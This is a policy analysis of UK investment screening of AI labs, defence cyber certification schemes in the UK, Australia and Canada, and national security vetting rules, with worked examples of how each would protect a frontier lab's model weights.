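Once officials accept a notification, they have 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in for a full examination. To call in a deal, the minister must reasonably suspect that someone has gained control or plans to, and that this may create a risk to national security.

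The minister can also call in a deal that nobody notified, but must do so within six months of learning of the deal and within five years of it taking place. The five-year limit does not apply if the buyer was required to notify and did not.

After a call-in, officials have another 30 working days, which they can extend by 45 if they reasonably believe there is a risk and need more time. With the initial 30-day review, this comes to 105 working days, or about five months. Any further extension requires the buyer's agreement. Time spent waiting for information or evidence that officials have demanded doesn't count toward these limits.

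During the review, the minister can make an interim order to stop the parties from doing anything that would undermine the eventual decision. An interim order could, for example, delay the transfer of a lab's source code or model weights to a buyer.

The minister must then either clear the deal or make a final order. To make an order, the minister must find that a risk is more likely than not and reasonably consider the order's terms necessary and proportionate. The order can block the deal, unwind it or allow it on conditions. Past conditions have included requirements for information, physical and personnel security, according to White & Case. The minister can also appoint someone to supervise compliance. Breaking an order without a reasonable excuse is an offence.

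An order can govern conduct abroad, but only by British nationals, UK residents, UK companies, and people or companies that do business in the UK. This would usually include a foreign lab with a London office. It might not include a foreign investor that does no business in the UK, although the government could still place conditions on the British company it invests in.

The government must publish a notice of each final order, but it need not disclose a review before then. It can omit commercially sensitive or secret details from the notice. Companies therefore have few detailed decisions to help them predict how officials will treat their own deals.

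### Licences, code and other assets

The government can also examine deals in which no shares change hands. The assets covered are land, physical property and information with economic value, including trade secrets, algorithms, source code and software. The Act does not mention model weights, but these would almost certainly qualify as information with economic value. The asset must be used in connection with activities in the UK or with supplying goods or services to people there.

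A buyer gains control of an asset by acquiring a right that lets it use the asset, use it more than before, or direct how it is used. A licence can be enough, as a 2022 case involving the University of Manchester showed.

The university had agreed to license its SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7 vision sensors to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. An ordinary image sensor sends raw data to a separate computer, but a SCAMP sensor has processors built in among its pixels and processes the image before sending it on (Mitchell, 2022, *UK government blocks sales of SCAMP technology to China*). This makes the system faster and leaves less work for other computers.

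The licence would have let the Chinese company develop, manufacture and sell products using the technology. The business department (BEIS), which then ran the screening system, blocked the licence on 20 July 2022. It explained in *Publication of notice of final order* (2022) that the technology had both civilian and military uses and could help build defence or technological capabilities that might threaten the UK. It said the risk would arise as soon as the intellectual property was transferred. The notice did not identify a particular weapon or military customer. The department varied the order in January 2023, according to its *Acquisition of know-how related to SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7 vision sensing technology* (2022).

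This was the first deal the government blocked under the Act, according to Stevens & Bolton's *First blocking of asset deal under NSI Act* (2022). Nobody had to notify the government of it, because the mandatory rules cover stakes in organisations and not purchases of assets. Officials learned of it through a voluntary notification.

Like the university, a frontier lab that licensed its weights to a foreign company would not have to notify the government, but ministers could block the licence. How the Act applies to selling access to a model over the internet is less clear, since a business customer acquires a right to use the model without receiving the weights. Officials would have little reason to call in purchases by ordinary customers, and the Act exempts individuals who acquire most kinds of asset for private purposes.

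The Act does not cover theft. A foreign intelligence service that copied the weights could use them without acquiring any legal right to them, so the government would have no acquisition to review.

### Which AI companies are on the sensitive list

The current definition of AI comes from the Notifiable Acquisition Regulations (2021), which ministers made under the Act. It covers technology for programming or training a device or software to pursue a specific objective by perceiving its environment through data, interpreting the data in a way that approximates abilities such as reasoning and planning, and making recommendations, predictions or decisions.

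A company is on the sensitive list if it researches AI, or develops or produces something that uses AI, for at least one of these purposes:

- identifying or tracking objects, people or events;
- advanced robotics;
- cyber security.

The 2021 regulations also apply only if the company does this work in the UK. A London team that trained a model to find software flaws would be covered, but a team that worked only on improving a chatbot's business letters could argue that it was not. The regulations refer to the purpose of the work, not to everything the finished model can do. The line is hard to draw for general-purpose models because the same model might write letters, track ships and defend a network.

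In July 2025 the government proposed that the Act's AI category no longer cover companies that only use off-the-shelf AI as an internal tool. It also proposed adding some kinds of AI development, including work that creates or improves AI capabilities. The addition would describe frontier labs better than the current list of purposes does, since their main business is improving models' general capabilities.

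Some of the 25 respondents who commented on the AI proposals thought they were still too broad. The UK Government (2026) replied on 12 March that it would limit the main part of the definition to organisations that create or modify AI systems. It would exclude routine business use of AI, the use of systems licensed from other companies, and some of the testing and modification that companies do when they install a system. It also promised to reconsider which kinds of testing matter for national security. The announced changes did not include a threshold based on computing power, which some respondents had suggested.

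The new rules do not appear to be in force. The government said in its press release, *Greater certainty for British businesses as national security investment rules refined*, that it planned to lay the regulations before Parliament later in 2026 and that the current rules would apply until the new ones took effect. After the government's annual report in July, White & Case wrote that the timetable was still unconfirmed. There is no sign that the government had laid the regulations by early December, so buyers should still use the 2022 definition.

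### Why a cleared company is a critical supplier

The sensitive list covers any company with a facility security clearance, whatever its technology. The current regulations class companies with "List X accreditation", the clearance's old name, as critical suppliers to government, because a buyer would gain power over the people who protect government secrets.

The planned regulations would replace the old name with "Facility Security Clearance" and add a requirement for Industry Personnel Security Assurance, the linked approval for managing staff security. They would also move some companies that handle less sensitive government data from the data infrastructure category to this one. A lab could therefore become a critical supplier through work below SECRET, depending on the services it provided and the department it served.

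The secrecy of clearances could cause trouble, because the buyer must notify the government but the company cannot advertise the clearance that makes notification necessary. A cleared company looking for investors should probably ask its contracting authority early what it may tell them.

### What the government did in 2025–26

The government received 1,324 notifications between April 2025 and March 2026, according to *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), the law firm Clifford Chance's summary of the Cabinet Office's annual report. This was 46 per cent more than two years earlier. The total included 1,135 mandatory notifications, 147 voluntary ones and 42 applications for retrospective approval.

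Officials called in 60 deals, including six that nobody had notified. They found those six through market monitoring, according to *NSIA report no 5* by the law firm Bristows. Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026) shows that during the year ministers cleared 44 called-in deals and made nine final orders, and buyers withdrew from four deals. Eight of the orders imposed conditions and one blocked the deal.

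AI was a small part of this activity. At least one call-in involved AI, because synthetic biology was the only one of the 17 areas with no call-ins. Clifford Chance does not list AI among the areas involved in the nine final orders. Five of those orders involved advanced materials and three data infrastructure. A deal can fall under several areas, so some of the companies may still have used AI.

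Buyers linked to the UK accounted for 72 per cent of accepted notifications and five of the nine final orders. Buyers linked to China accounted for 2 per cent of notifications but 30 per cent of call-ins, according to White & Case. The notification rules are the same for all buyers, but officials examine buyers linked to China far more often.

### Whether buyers have to notify too many deals

Lawyers who advise investors complain that the government makes buyers report far too many harmless deals. Only 4.4 per cent of the notified deals that officials reviewed led to a call-in, and 0.4 per cent to a final order. Clifford Chance considers the number of notifications very high compared with similar systems in other major countries. Officials also took longer to accept mandatory notifications, averaging 11 working days, up from seven a year earlier. The 30-day review starts only after acceptance.

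The penalties encourage buyers to notify the government when they are unsure whether a company is on the sensitive list, because failing to notify risks a void deal and prosecution. In practice the government has been lenient. It identified 42 possible cases of buyers completing a notifiable deal without approval that year and accepted assurances that they would not do it again. It has never fined anyone for failing to notify.

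The government presents the same figures as a success. The Cabinet Office press release *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026) emphasised that 95.6 per cent of the notifications reviewed were cleared without further action. Ministers argue that the vast majority of investment is harmless and proceeds quickly, while the system catches the few dangerous deals. They also defend broad definitions for technologies that many other industries depend on. When respondents asked for a narrower definition of semiconductors, the government replied that this would leave significant gaps.

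Officials may have to look at many deals to find a dangerous one, so a low rate of call-ins does not prove that the system is wasteful. It would be more useful to know how many dangerous deals they would have found without compulsory notification. Their own monitoring works to some extent, since it found the six un-notified deals, but nobody knows how many it misses.

The planned reforms are unlikely to settle the argument. In 2025 the government estimated that they would result in between 10 fewer and 35 more mandatory notifications a year, including one to ten fewer for AI. Even ten fewer would be less than 1 per cent of the 2025–26 total. The March changes to the AI definition may reduce the number further, but Taylor Wessing (2026) and Norton Rose Fulbright's *UK National Security and Investment Act* both doubted that the reforms as a whole would make much difference. A separate plan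 to exempt some reorganisations within a corporate group might help more.

Governments may also change their minds about what to protect. *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a September 2026 commentary from the defence research institute RUSI, described investment screening since 2024 as caught between protecting national security and attracting investment.

Requiring notification before a deal closes makes good sense for AI, because ministers can order a buyer to return shares but cannot be sure of recovering every copy of a model. The current duty covers share purchases, where early notice matters less, but not asset deals. An investor that buys 26 per cent of a lab must notify the government even if it never sees the weights, but a company that licenses a full copy of them does not have to. The existing Act lets ministers extend compulsory notification to particular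 kinds of asset, so closing this gap would not require a new one.

### The Gulf fund raises its stake

Suppose the American lab's London subsidiary has its facility security clearance, and the Gulf fund wants to raise its stake from 6 to 26 per cent by buying shares from the parent. The fund must notify the government first, because it would pass 25 per cent of a critical supplier. Other deals would have different results:

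| The fund's plan | Must it notify? | Can the government call it in? |
|---|---|---|
| Go from 6% to 24% | No | Only if this gives the fund material influence for the first time |
| Go from 6% to 26% | Yes | Yes |
| Later go from 26% to 51% | Yes | Yes |
| Buy no shares but license the weights | No | Yes, if the weights are used in connection with the UK |

The first row contains a possible loophole. The fund has a director on the board, so it may already have material influence. If so, increasing its stake to 24 per cent would not count as gaining control, and the government could not call in the increase under the Act. The government might still be able to examine the original 6 per cent purchase if the time limits had not passed.

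A similar case suggests what might happen at 26 per cent. In 2025 a subsidiary of Mubadala, an investment company owned by the Abu Dhabi government, sought to buy 7.82 per cent of Paragraf, a British graphene company, and later increase its stake to 12.8 per cent. The government treated the purchase as giving material influence, although both figures are well below 25 per cent. According to the UK Government's *Acquisition of fully diluted 12.8% of shareholding in Paragraf Limited* (2025), ministers approved it on condition that the parties met requirements on information security, operations and governance, in order to protect Paragraf's intellectual property.

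Ministers might accept the Gulf fund on similar terms. They could require the subsidiary to keep the fund away from its weights and source code, restrict the fund's director, and have someone check that the rules worked. They could also block the purchase if they thought no conditions would be enough. In 2025–26, reviews that ended in a final order took a median of 122 working days from notification to order, or nearly six months, including days when the clock was stopped. The fund and the lab would need to allow for this delay if the lab was relying on the money.

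The office that grants clearances would also review the new ownership, and it could withdraw the subsidiary's clearance even after approval under the Act.

The sale would also reduce the American parent's stake in its subsidiary from 94 to 74 per cent, which does not require notification. But if the parent later bought back even 1 per cent of the shares, its stake would reach 75 per cent and it would have to notify the government of the increase.

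The fund could instead buy 26 per cent of the parent. The British government could also call in that deal if the parent did business or had customers in the UK. Ministers would find it harder to control what happened in California, although they could impose conditions on the parent's conduct abroad if it did business in the UK.

### A lab that nobody is buying

If the fund kept its 6 per cent and nobody else bought in, the Act would place no continuing security duty on the lab, such as vetting its engineers, meeting a cyber security standard or reporting a theft of its weights. Officials could not use the Act to inspect the lab simply because its latest model had become dangerous.

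The result can be rather arbitrary. A lab with a new Gulf investor might have to follow legally binding rules for protecting its weights, while a rival with an equally capable model but no new investors would not. The rules would also be designed to address the risk from that investor, so they might do little to stop hackers or a dishonest employee.

Ministers are seeking other powers over AI companies through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. An amendment tabled on 19 October 2026 would help the government establish how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described it as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies, wherever they are based, and test their systems. Powers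 like these could apply to a lab even if no one was buying it.

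## Cyber security certification for defence suppliers

A cleared company keeps classified files on computer systems that officials have approved individually, but most of its other work happens on ordinary networks. The small software company that analyses SECRET radar recordings would keep them on an approved system, and its email, payroll and source code on normal laptops and rented cloud servers. A foreign intelligence service that broke into those laptops or servers could learn which engineers work on the project and what they are building. A criminal gang could lock the company's files and stop the work.

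Running everyday networks like classified systems would be expensive and impractical, since staff need to browse the web and email customers. Governments therefore set lighter rules for everyday networks and rely more on companies and commercial assessors to check compliance. The British rules aim to keep suppliers operating as well as to protect information. The Canadian rules protect "specified information", which is sensitive but unclassified. It includes unpublished contract details and information about controlled goods, according to a news release from the Government of Canada (2026).

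### The UK: four levels of cyber risk

In the UK, a project team rates the cyber risk of each defence contract from 0 (very low) to 3 (substantial). Bidders then assess themselves against the requirements for that level in an online questionnaire, which software scores immediately, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Cyber Security Model*. A bidder that falls short can submit an improvement plan, which becomes part of the contract. A contract clause, DEFCON 658, makes the rules binding. The main contractor must also assess the risk of each subcontract, and its subcontractors do the same for theirs.

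The current version of these rules took effect on 3 December 2025, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Implementation of CSM (v4) and revocation of Interim measures* (2025). It again requires suppliers to update their answers to a questionnaire every year, a requirement the ministry had paused more than four years earlier, in 2021.

The Ministry of Defence's *Cyber Security Standard for Suppliers* (2024), also known as Defence Standard 05-138, lists the controls for each level:

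- Level 0 has 3 controls: a Cyber Essentials certificate, compliance with data protection law, and systems that can withstand attacks and failures.
- Level 1 has 101, including yearly penetration tests, staff background checks and a list of approved programs.
- Level 2 has 138, including board-level direction of security, multi-factor login for sensitive systems and tools to prevent data leaks.
- Level 3 has 143, including threat intelligence and round-the-clock monitoring.

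Cyber Essentials is a government-backed certificate in basic security for organisations of any kind, covering firewalls, secure settings, updates, access control and malware protection. *Two answers now fail Cyber Essentials outright* (Heaton, 2026) explains that, since April 2026, applicants fail automatically if they have not turned on multi-factor login for every cloud service that offers it. They also fail if they take more than 14 days to install high-risk security updates. Levels 2 and 3 require Cyber Essentials Plus, for which an assessor tests the company's systems.

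### Getting a certificate from an outside assessor

The questionnaire is a self-assessment. Since May 2025, a company has also been able to pay an outside assessor to check its controls under the Defence Cyber Certification scheme. IASME, the company that manages the scheme for the ministry, trains commercial certification bodies to do the assessments.

According to IASME's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the applicant first explains in writing how it meets each control and submits evidence. The assessor then examines random samples to see whether the controls work as described, and only this practical stage counts towards the result. Certificates last three years, during which the company must renew Cyber Essentials and confirm that it still meets the controls each year. A company that wants to move up a level needs a complete new assessment, even if it lacks only a few controls.

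Lockheed Martin, the American defence contractor, received the first Level 3 certificate. In an interview for the Ministry of Defence's *Building cyber resilience in the UK one step at a time* (2026), the company's information security officer, James Shortle, said that deciding which parts of such a large organisation to include had been complex. He counted more than 300 requirements at Level 3, each needing several pieces of evidence. His count is higher than the 143 controls because many of them have several parts.

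### Whether British contracts require certification

Contracts require suppliers to implement the controls, but not all require certification. IASME describes certification as "currently not mandatory", but the ministry can require it in a particular contract and has told suppliers to expect this more often.

The ministry has also asked all its industry partners to reach Level 0 by 31 December 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence's *One Year of Defence Cyber Certification* (2026). This is a request, but the ministry expects Level 0 to become a baseline requirement. Most companies would find it easy to meet, since Level 0 requires little more than Cyber Essentials certification.

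Certification does not yet save suppliers much paperwork. The Ministry of Defence's *Use of Defence Cyber Certification (DCC) as assurance of control requirements* (2026) requires buyers to accept a certificate at the required level or higher as proof of the controls. But suppliers must still fill in the whole questionnaire, because the online system does not recognise certificates.

Any organisation can apply, including foreign organisations and those with no defence work. A frontier lab could therefore get a Level 3 certificate without a sponsor.

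### Australia's Essential Eight

The Essential Eight are cyber security measures from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. Members of Australia's Defence Industry Security Program must apply them to the systems they use to correspond with Defence. The directorate grades each measure from Maturity Level 0 to 3, and members need at least Level 2 in all eight.

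| Measure | Examples of what Maturity Level 2 demands |
|---|---|
| Patch applications | Fix critical flaws in online services within 48 hours; update browsers and office software within two weeks |
| Patch operating systems | Fix critical flaws in internet-facing servers within 48 hours; update workstations within a month |
| Multi-factor authentication | Use a login method that a fake website cannot capture |
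| Restrict administrative privileges | Remove administrator access after 45 days without use, or after a year unless someone renews it |
| Application control | Let only approved programs run on workstations and internet-facing servers |
| Restrict Microsoft Office macros | Block macros, small programs inside documents, for staff who do not need them |
| User application hardening | Stop office software from launching other programs |
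| Regular backups | Prevent most administrators from changing or deleting backups |

The directorate designed Level 2 to defend against attackers who are somewhat more capable than opportunists and will spend more time on a target. It warns that even Level 3 will not stop an attacker with enough time, money and determination.

Applicants describe their defences in a questionnaire, and Defence officials assess the answers. The Australian Department of Defence's rules provide for the standard to change if the directorate replaces the Essential Eight. The department already plans to reassess members under a newer framework.

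### Canada's three levels

The Canadian Program for Cyber Security Certification is newer and only partly in operation. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security adapted the program's standard from NIST SP 800-171, an American list of requirements for contractors that hold sensitive unclassified government information.

The government introduced Level 1 on 14 April 2026. A supplier checks its own systems against 13 requirements and attests that it meets them all. The government planned to include Level 1 in selected defence contracts from summer 2026. In this first phase, suppliers need the certificate only when they win a contract, so they can bid without one.

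Level 2 will cover all 97 requirements in the standard, and accredited outside assessors will check compliance. Level 3 will add requirements, and the Department of National Defence will assess companies for it. In April the Government of Canada said only that it would introduce the two levels "in the coming years". Until Level 2 begins, the program depends entirely on suppliers' honesty and their ability to judge their own systems.

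| Scheme | Controls | Who checks | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK questionnaire, Levels 0–3 | 3, 101, 138 or 143 | The company | Every year |
| UK certificate, Levels 0–3 | The same | Outside assessor | Every three years; the company confirms compliance each year |
| Australia, all members | Eight measures at Maturity Level 2 | The company, then Defence officials | On joining; yearly report; audits of selected members |
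| Canada, Level 1 | 13 | The company | Every year |
| Canada, Level 2 | 97 | Outside assessor | No start date in the April announcement |
| Canada, Level 3 | More than 97 | Department of National Defence | No start date in the April announcement |

The British figures come from the defence standard. IASME's *Defence Cyber Certification* counts one more control at Level 2 and at Level 3.

### Why one certificate does not replace another

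A company applying to join the Australian program can submit documents from three other standards: ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security; NIST SP 800-171; and the British defence standard. The Australian Department of Defence accepts these documents only as partial evidence because the standards are "not equivalent" to the Essential Eight, so the company must still show how it meets all eight measures.

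The department does not explain the differences in detail. ISO 27001 lets a company choose many of its controls based on its own view of the risks, so two certified companies can have quite different defences. NIST SP 800-171 requires companies to fix flaws promptly but does not set the same deadlines as Australia. The British standard requires multi-factor login for sensitive systems but does not require a method that resists fake websites. A certificate might also cover different computers from those the company uses to write to Defence.

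The British scheme is no more lenient about other certificates. IASME says that none of them proves compliance with the defence standard, although applicants can reuse evidence. The British government's *Mapping document* (2024) shows where the standard overlaps with others, including ISO 27001 and NIST SP 800-171. It does not cover the Essential Eight. A frontier lab with subsidiaries in London, Canberra and Ottawa could therefore write up many of its controls once but would have to go through three separate processes.

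Canadian suppliers care most about the United States, where many of them sell. Joël Lightbound, the minister responsible for procurement, cited "harmonization with the United States requirements" as a benefit of the program. Similar requirements should make it cheaper to comply with both countries' rules. But the announcement included no American commitment to accept Canadian certificates, so a Canadian company working for the Pentagon will probably have to prove its compliance separately.

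Future US requirements are also unclear. The equivalent US scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), was due to make outside assessments compulsory for many contractors from 10 November 2026. The Pentagon suspended this phase in July after government research suggested that it would drive many companies out of defence work, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026). A task force had 60 days to recommend reforms. The suspension was still in place at the end of August, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026).

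*CMMC* (Alspach, 2026) reported that the Pentagon can still require contractors to assess themselves. If it keeps relying on self-assessment, Canada's Level 2 could have stricter checks than the American scheme it was meant to match. The Pentagon also enforces an older version of NIST SP 800-171 (Revision 2) than the one Canada based its standard on (Revision 3).

### Whether the British standard covers model weights

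If the American lab's London subsidiary gets a Level 3 certificate, the British cyber standard, unlike the clearance rules, could cover weights that the lab made for itself. The standard applies to a supplier's business-critical operations and any data they need, "irrespective of ownership", according to the Ministry of Defence's *Update to DEFSTAN 05-138 (Issue 4) covering narrative* (2026). A lab sells access to its models, so the servers that run them are clearly business-critical, and those servers need the weights.

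It is harder to say whether the standard covers a research cluster holding an unreleased model. The company decides which operations are critical by asking whether losing or compromising something would seriously damage its ability to operate. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so the lab could keep serving customers. The subsidiary might therefore argue that the cluster is outside the standard, though the assessor could disagree.

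The certificate also covers only the legal entity that the assessor examined, so it would not apply to a copy of the same weights that the parent kept in California. The parent could join the certification if the scheme's managers approved a group arrangement.

### What the controls would stop

If an intruder tricked one of the subsidiary's engineers into revealing a password, multi-factor login would probably stop the intruder from using it, because the system would require a second proof of identity. A more skilled intruder might set up a fake login page that captured the second proof as well. Australia's stricter rule would block this attack, but the British standard might not.

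Once inside, the intruder might try to run a program that finds and copies the weights. From Level 1 upwards, the British standard requires companies to block any program that is not on an approved list. RAND placed this kind of control at SL4, so a fairly low British level includes a measure associated with strong protection. However, the rule applies to the company's "corporate environment", and a lab might argue that this excludes a cluster where researchers run new code every day.

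The intruder would then have to send the weights out. The standard requires the company's network to connect only to outside systems on an approved list, which should block a transfer to an unknown server. The intruder could try an approved cloud storage service instead. At Levels 2 and 3, companies must test every year whether someone could smuggle data out through authorised or hidden channels, so the lab might already have found and closed this route. At Level 3, the lab would also have people or tools monitoring its systems day and night.

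These controls would make theft considerably harder for an ordinary criminal. They would be less useful against an administrator who had permission to handle the weights and knew what the monitoring staff looked for. The standard limits administrators' privileges and requires companies to divide sensitive duties, but it does not require a second person to approve each copy of the weights. The Australian Department of Defence says Australian members must also run an insider threat program suited to their size and risks. This might help colleagues notice and report suspicious behaviour, but it would not physically prevent the copying.

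### What the schemes do not ask for

The British standard does not mention accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. At Levels 2 and 3, companies must protect stored data and prevent leaks through memory that several users share. But an accelerator needs the weights in usable form while it runs the model. The standard does not require hardware that keeps the weights encrypted in memory, so someone who controlled the machine might be able to read them there.

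A lab could meet every British control without limiting how much data can leave its network. One terabyte takes a little over two hours to send through a connection of one gigabit per second. If the lab capped outgoing traffic from the servers holding its model weights at 10 megabits per second, the same transfer would take more than nine days.

The British standard does not define the attacker a Level 3 company should be able to resist. It refers to "new and evolving threats", whereas British policy for TOP SECRET information names determined hostile states. Level 3 has only five more controls than Level 2. Some of them, especially continuous monitoring and threat intelligence, would help against a foreign intelligence service, but the standard does not require a test that imitates one. The compulsory yearly penetration test covers internet-facing systems, so it could miss what an intruder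 might do after getting inside.

The British standard is also weak on staff vetting. It calls for companies to have a policy for government security vetting, but notes that they can normally get staff vetted only after winning a contract that requires it. A lab without government work could therefore get the certificate with only ordinary background checks, which might not reveal an engineer's ties to a foreign intelligence service.

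Australia and Canada offer even less protection for model weights. The Australian rule covers systems used to correspond with Defence, which would not normally include an AI cluster. Canada's scheme protects specified information, which would not normally include a commercial model. The Canadian scheme might apply if the weights counted as controlled goods information or if a lab trained a model on protected government data.

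The British standard sets only minimum requirements, so a government project team buying a lab's model could add stronger ones to the contract, such as limits on outgoing data, encrypted accelerator memory and approval by two people before anyone copies the weights. The lab would have to meet these requirements for the length of the contract. They would be most useful if they covered every copy of the weights, including those on the servers the lab uses for its commercial customers.

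## Nationality and residency rules in security vetting

Cyber controls do little to stop an engineer who has permission to handle a model's weights. Governments have the same problem with people who handle secrets, so they vet those people before giving them access. The UK, Australia and Canada all have vetting levels that roughly match their classification levels, but they treat foreigners differently. The UK mainly considers how long a person has lived there, Australia requires citizenship at every level, and Canada requires it only for Top Secret.

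### The UK: years of residence

The Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) is the basic British check for access to OFFICIAL information, but it is not a formal clearance. An employer confirms a recruit's identity, right to work, employment history and unspent criminal convictions. The UK Government's *Baseline Personnel Security Standard BPSS Policy* (2024) lets employers hire someone with limited UK residency if they manage the risk, so a newcomer to the country can pass.

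Security Check (SC), the usual clearance for SECRET, adds a questionnaire and checks of credit records, spent convictions and the files of MI5, the domestic security service. Officials interview applicants only if these checks leave concerns. Developed Vetting (DV), for TOP SECRET, adds a full review of the applicant's finances, a detailed interview and interviews with referees, according to the government guide *National security vetting* (2024).

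Applicants normally need five years' residence in the UK for SC and ten for DV, according to *5 common reasons for a security clearance refusal in the UK*, an article from the recruitment site Security Cleared Jobs. The official policy, the Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018), gives only a range of three to ten years, depending on the level. The requirement is meant to ensure that officials have enough records to check. Shorter residence is "not necessarily a bar", but officials must decide whether they can learn enough about the applicant in other ways.

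Relatively few posts are now open only to UK nationals, according to UK Security Vetting's *Vetting explained* (2025). Researchers at the core sites of Dstl, the defence laboratory, must be UK nationals with unrestricted clearances, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence research security* (2026). A few other roles involve information marked UK EYES ONLY and may exclude dual nationals as well as foreigners.

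The UK Space Agency describes a stricter test. It tells companies that staff need an "acceptable nationality profile", which rules out dual nationality with unnamed "restricted countries". The agency does not grant clearances itself, so its guide is weaker evidence than the vetting unit's own.

Officials can also grant a clearance with restrictions to reduce a particular risk or conflict of interest, according to *SC* (2024), a guide for applicants. For example, they might clear an engineer but keep them off projects that concern the country where their parents live.

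### Australia: citizens only, with a narrow waiver

Australia's vetting agency, AGSVA (2025), lists four clearance levels. Baseline gives access to PROTECTED information, Negative Vetting 1 to SECRET and Negative Vetting 2 to TOP SECRET. Positive Vetting adds TOP SECRET material under special restrictions, such as code words. According to Defence Connect's *Australia overhauls top-level security clearances*, TOP SECRET – Privileged Access, a clearance run by the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation, has replaced Positive Vetting.

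Applicants for an Australian security clearance must be Australian citizens with a background that officials can check, including ten years of addresses for both Negative Vetting levels. A French researcher who has lived in Sydney for 11 years therefore cannot get even a Baseline clearance without a waiver, although the same person might qualify for the UK's Developed Vetting after 11 years in London.

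AGSVA's *Employment screening* explains that officials may consider a waiver in exceptional circumstances, such as when:

- the person is necessary to a critical objective;
- the employer cannot redesign the job to avoid classified material;
- no Australian citizen can do the job;
- the job does not conflict with the person's allegiance to another country;
- the person is a permanent resident who is seeking citizenship and should get it within a reasonable time.

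A frontier lab might make this case for a leading specialist in a rare field but would struggle to make it for an ordinary software engineer. A foreign national can also rely on a clearance from their own government if Australia recognises it.

### Canada: a new rule for Top Secret

Canada does not require citizenship for a Secret clearance or for reliability status, which covers Protected A and B information. For Secret, screeners add to the ten-year background check an assessment from the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), which looks for involvement in espionage and other threats to the country.

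Canada has restricted Top Secret clearance to citizens since 6 January 2025, when the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Security Screening* (2025) took effect. The rule applies to contractors as well as government employees. Non-citizens who already held the clearance can keep it until it expires, or until January 2030 at the latest. The President of the Treasury Board can grant temporary exceptions to the directive, and these might in principle cover the citizenship rule.

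The change also made internet searches, police inquiries and interviews standard in Top Secret screening, according to the Department of National Defence's *Is your security clearance up to date?* (2026).

Applicants at any level who have lived abroad for more than six months in a row must account for that time. They can use police certificates, letters from an embassy or university, or information from an allied government's screening agency. If CSIS cannot find out enough to assess someone, officials may refuse the clearance for that reason alone.

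### How long vetting takes

| Level | UK | Australia | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | No national figure; the employer does the check | 1 month | 7 business days, or 120 if complex |
| SECRET | Not published; target of 25 days in 2022 | 3 months | A further 75 business days, or 120 if complex |
| TOP SECRET | Not published; target of 95 days in 2022 | 4 months | Not listed |

The Canadian figures come from Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Costs and processing times for personnel security screenings*. A case counts as complex if the applicant lived abroad for six months or more during the period under review. A researcher who moved to Toronto from abroad last year could therefore wait 240 business days, or about 11 months, for a Secret clearance.

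Canadian officials tried to shorten the queue for security screening in 2021, after finding that more than 80 per cent of the private-sector staff they had screened over five years had no link to a contract that required screening. With a few exceptions, they now screen people only for a specific contract, tender or multinational programme. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Phase 1 of changes to the security screening process* set a target of 35 business days for simple Secret cases, but the department still lists 75.

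The Australian processing times are AGSVA guidelines that the Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry gives its job applicants. They run from when AGSVA has a complete application, so a missing document can make the total wait longer.

Most British figures are out of date. In September 2022 the vetting unit completed only 15 per cent of Security Checks and Counter Terrorist Checks within 25 days, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023). In April 2022 it had completed 7 per cent of Developed Vetting cases within 95 days. By November 2022 the rates had risen to 36 and 54 per cent respectively.

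Ministers no longer give such figures. In November 2025 Jarvis, the Cabinet Office minister, would not give average times for each level or the share of Developed Vetting cases completed within 95 days, according to Parallel Parliament's *Vetting* (2025) and *Government Departments* (2025). Officials review the targets regularly, so the targets may no longer be 25 and 95 days. HMGCC, a government engineering centre, tells applicants in its *Application process* to expect three to four months.

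### What vetting can and cannot detect

Vetting officers look for reasons someone might abuse their access or give in to pressure. A British interview usually lasts about three hours and covers family, money, drug use, foreign travel and general political views, according to UK Security Vetting's *United Kingdom Security Vetting*. An applicant is rarely refused clearance because of an embarrassing secret, but can be refused for lying about it.

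These checks are good at finding debts, convictions, false job histories and known links to foreign intelligence services. They are much worse at detecting someone recruited by a foreign service who has no debts or criminal record. Canadian officials even treat a CSIS assessment with no adverse findings as a point in the applicant's favour.

A person's circumstances can also change after vetting. The Cabinet Office calls the checks a "snapshot", and an engineer who passes honestly may fall into debt or meet a foreign intelligence officer a year later. British officials may go ten years without formally reviewing a Security Check, or seven for Developed Vetting, though they can schedule an earlier review if they see a particular risk. Canada now repeats some financial, internet and criminal record checks between renewals. Even perfect vetting would not stop a hacker who had taken over a loyal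 engineer's account.

### Ten researchers in three countries

Suppose the American lab has a team of ten researchers in London, and teams with the same mix of people in Canberra and Ottawa. A "local" citizen is a citizen of the country where the team works. The table shows the highest level each person could reach if:

- a sponsor has a contract that justifies clearing all ten;
- everyone passes the checks on character, money and loyalty;
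- nobody has a foreign clearance, and officials grant no waivers or exceptions;
- British officials insist on five years' continuous residence for SECRET and ten for TOP SECRET, reserve none of the posts for British nationals, and refuse dual nationals of a hostile state;
- Australian and Canadian officials accept dual nationals and can verify time spent anywhere except in the hostile state.

| Researcher | London | Canberra | Ottawa |
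|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Local citizen, lifelong resident | TOP SECRET | TOP SECRET | TOP SECRET |
| 2. Local citizen, lifelong resident | TOP SECRET | TOP SECRET | TOP SECRET |
| 3. Local citizen, back for 2 years after 8 in the United States | None | TOP SECRET | TOP SECRET |
| 4. Local and French citizen, resident 12 years | TOP SECRET | TOP SECRET | TOP SECRET |
| 5. Citizen of the local and a hostile state, resident 11 years | None | TOP SECRET | TOP SECRET |
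| 6. French citizen, resident 11 years | TOP SECRET | None | SECRET |
| 7. Indian citizen, resident 6 years | SECRET | None | SECRET |
| 8. American citizen, resident 4 years | None | None | SECRET |
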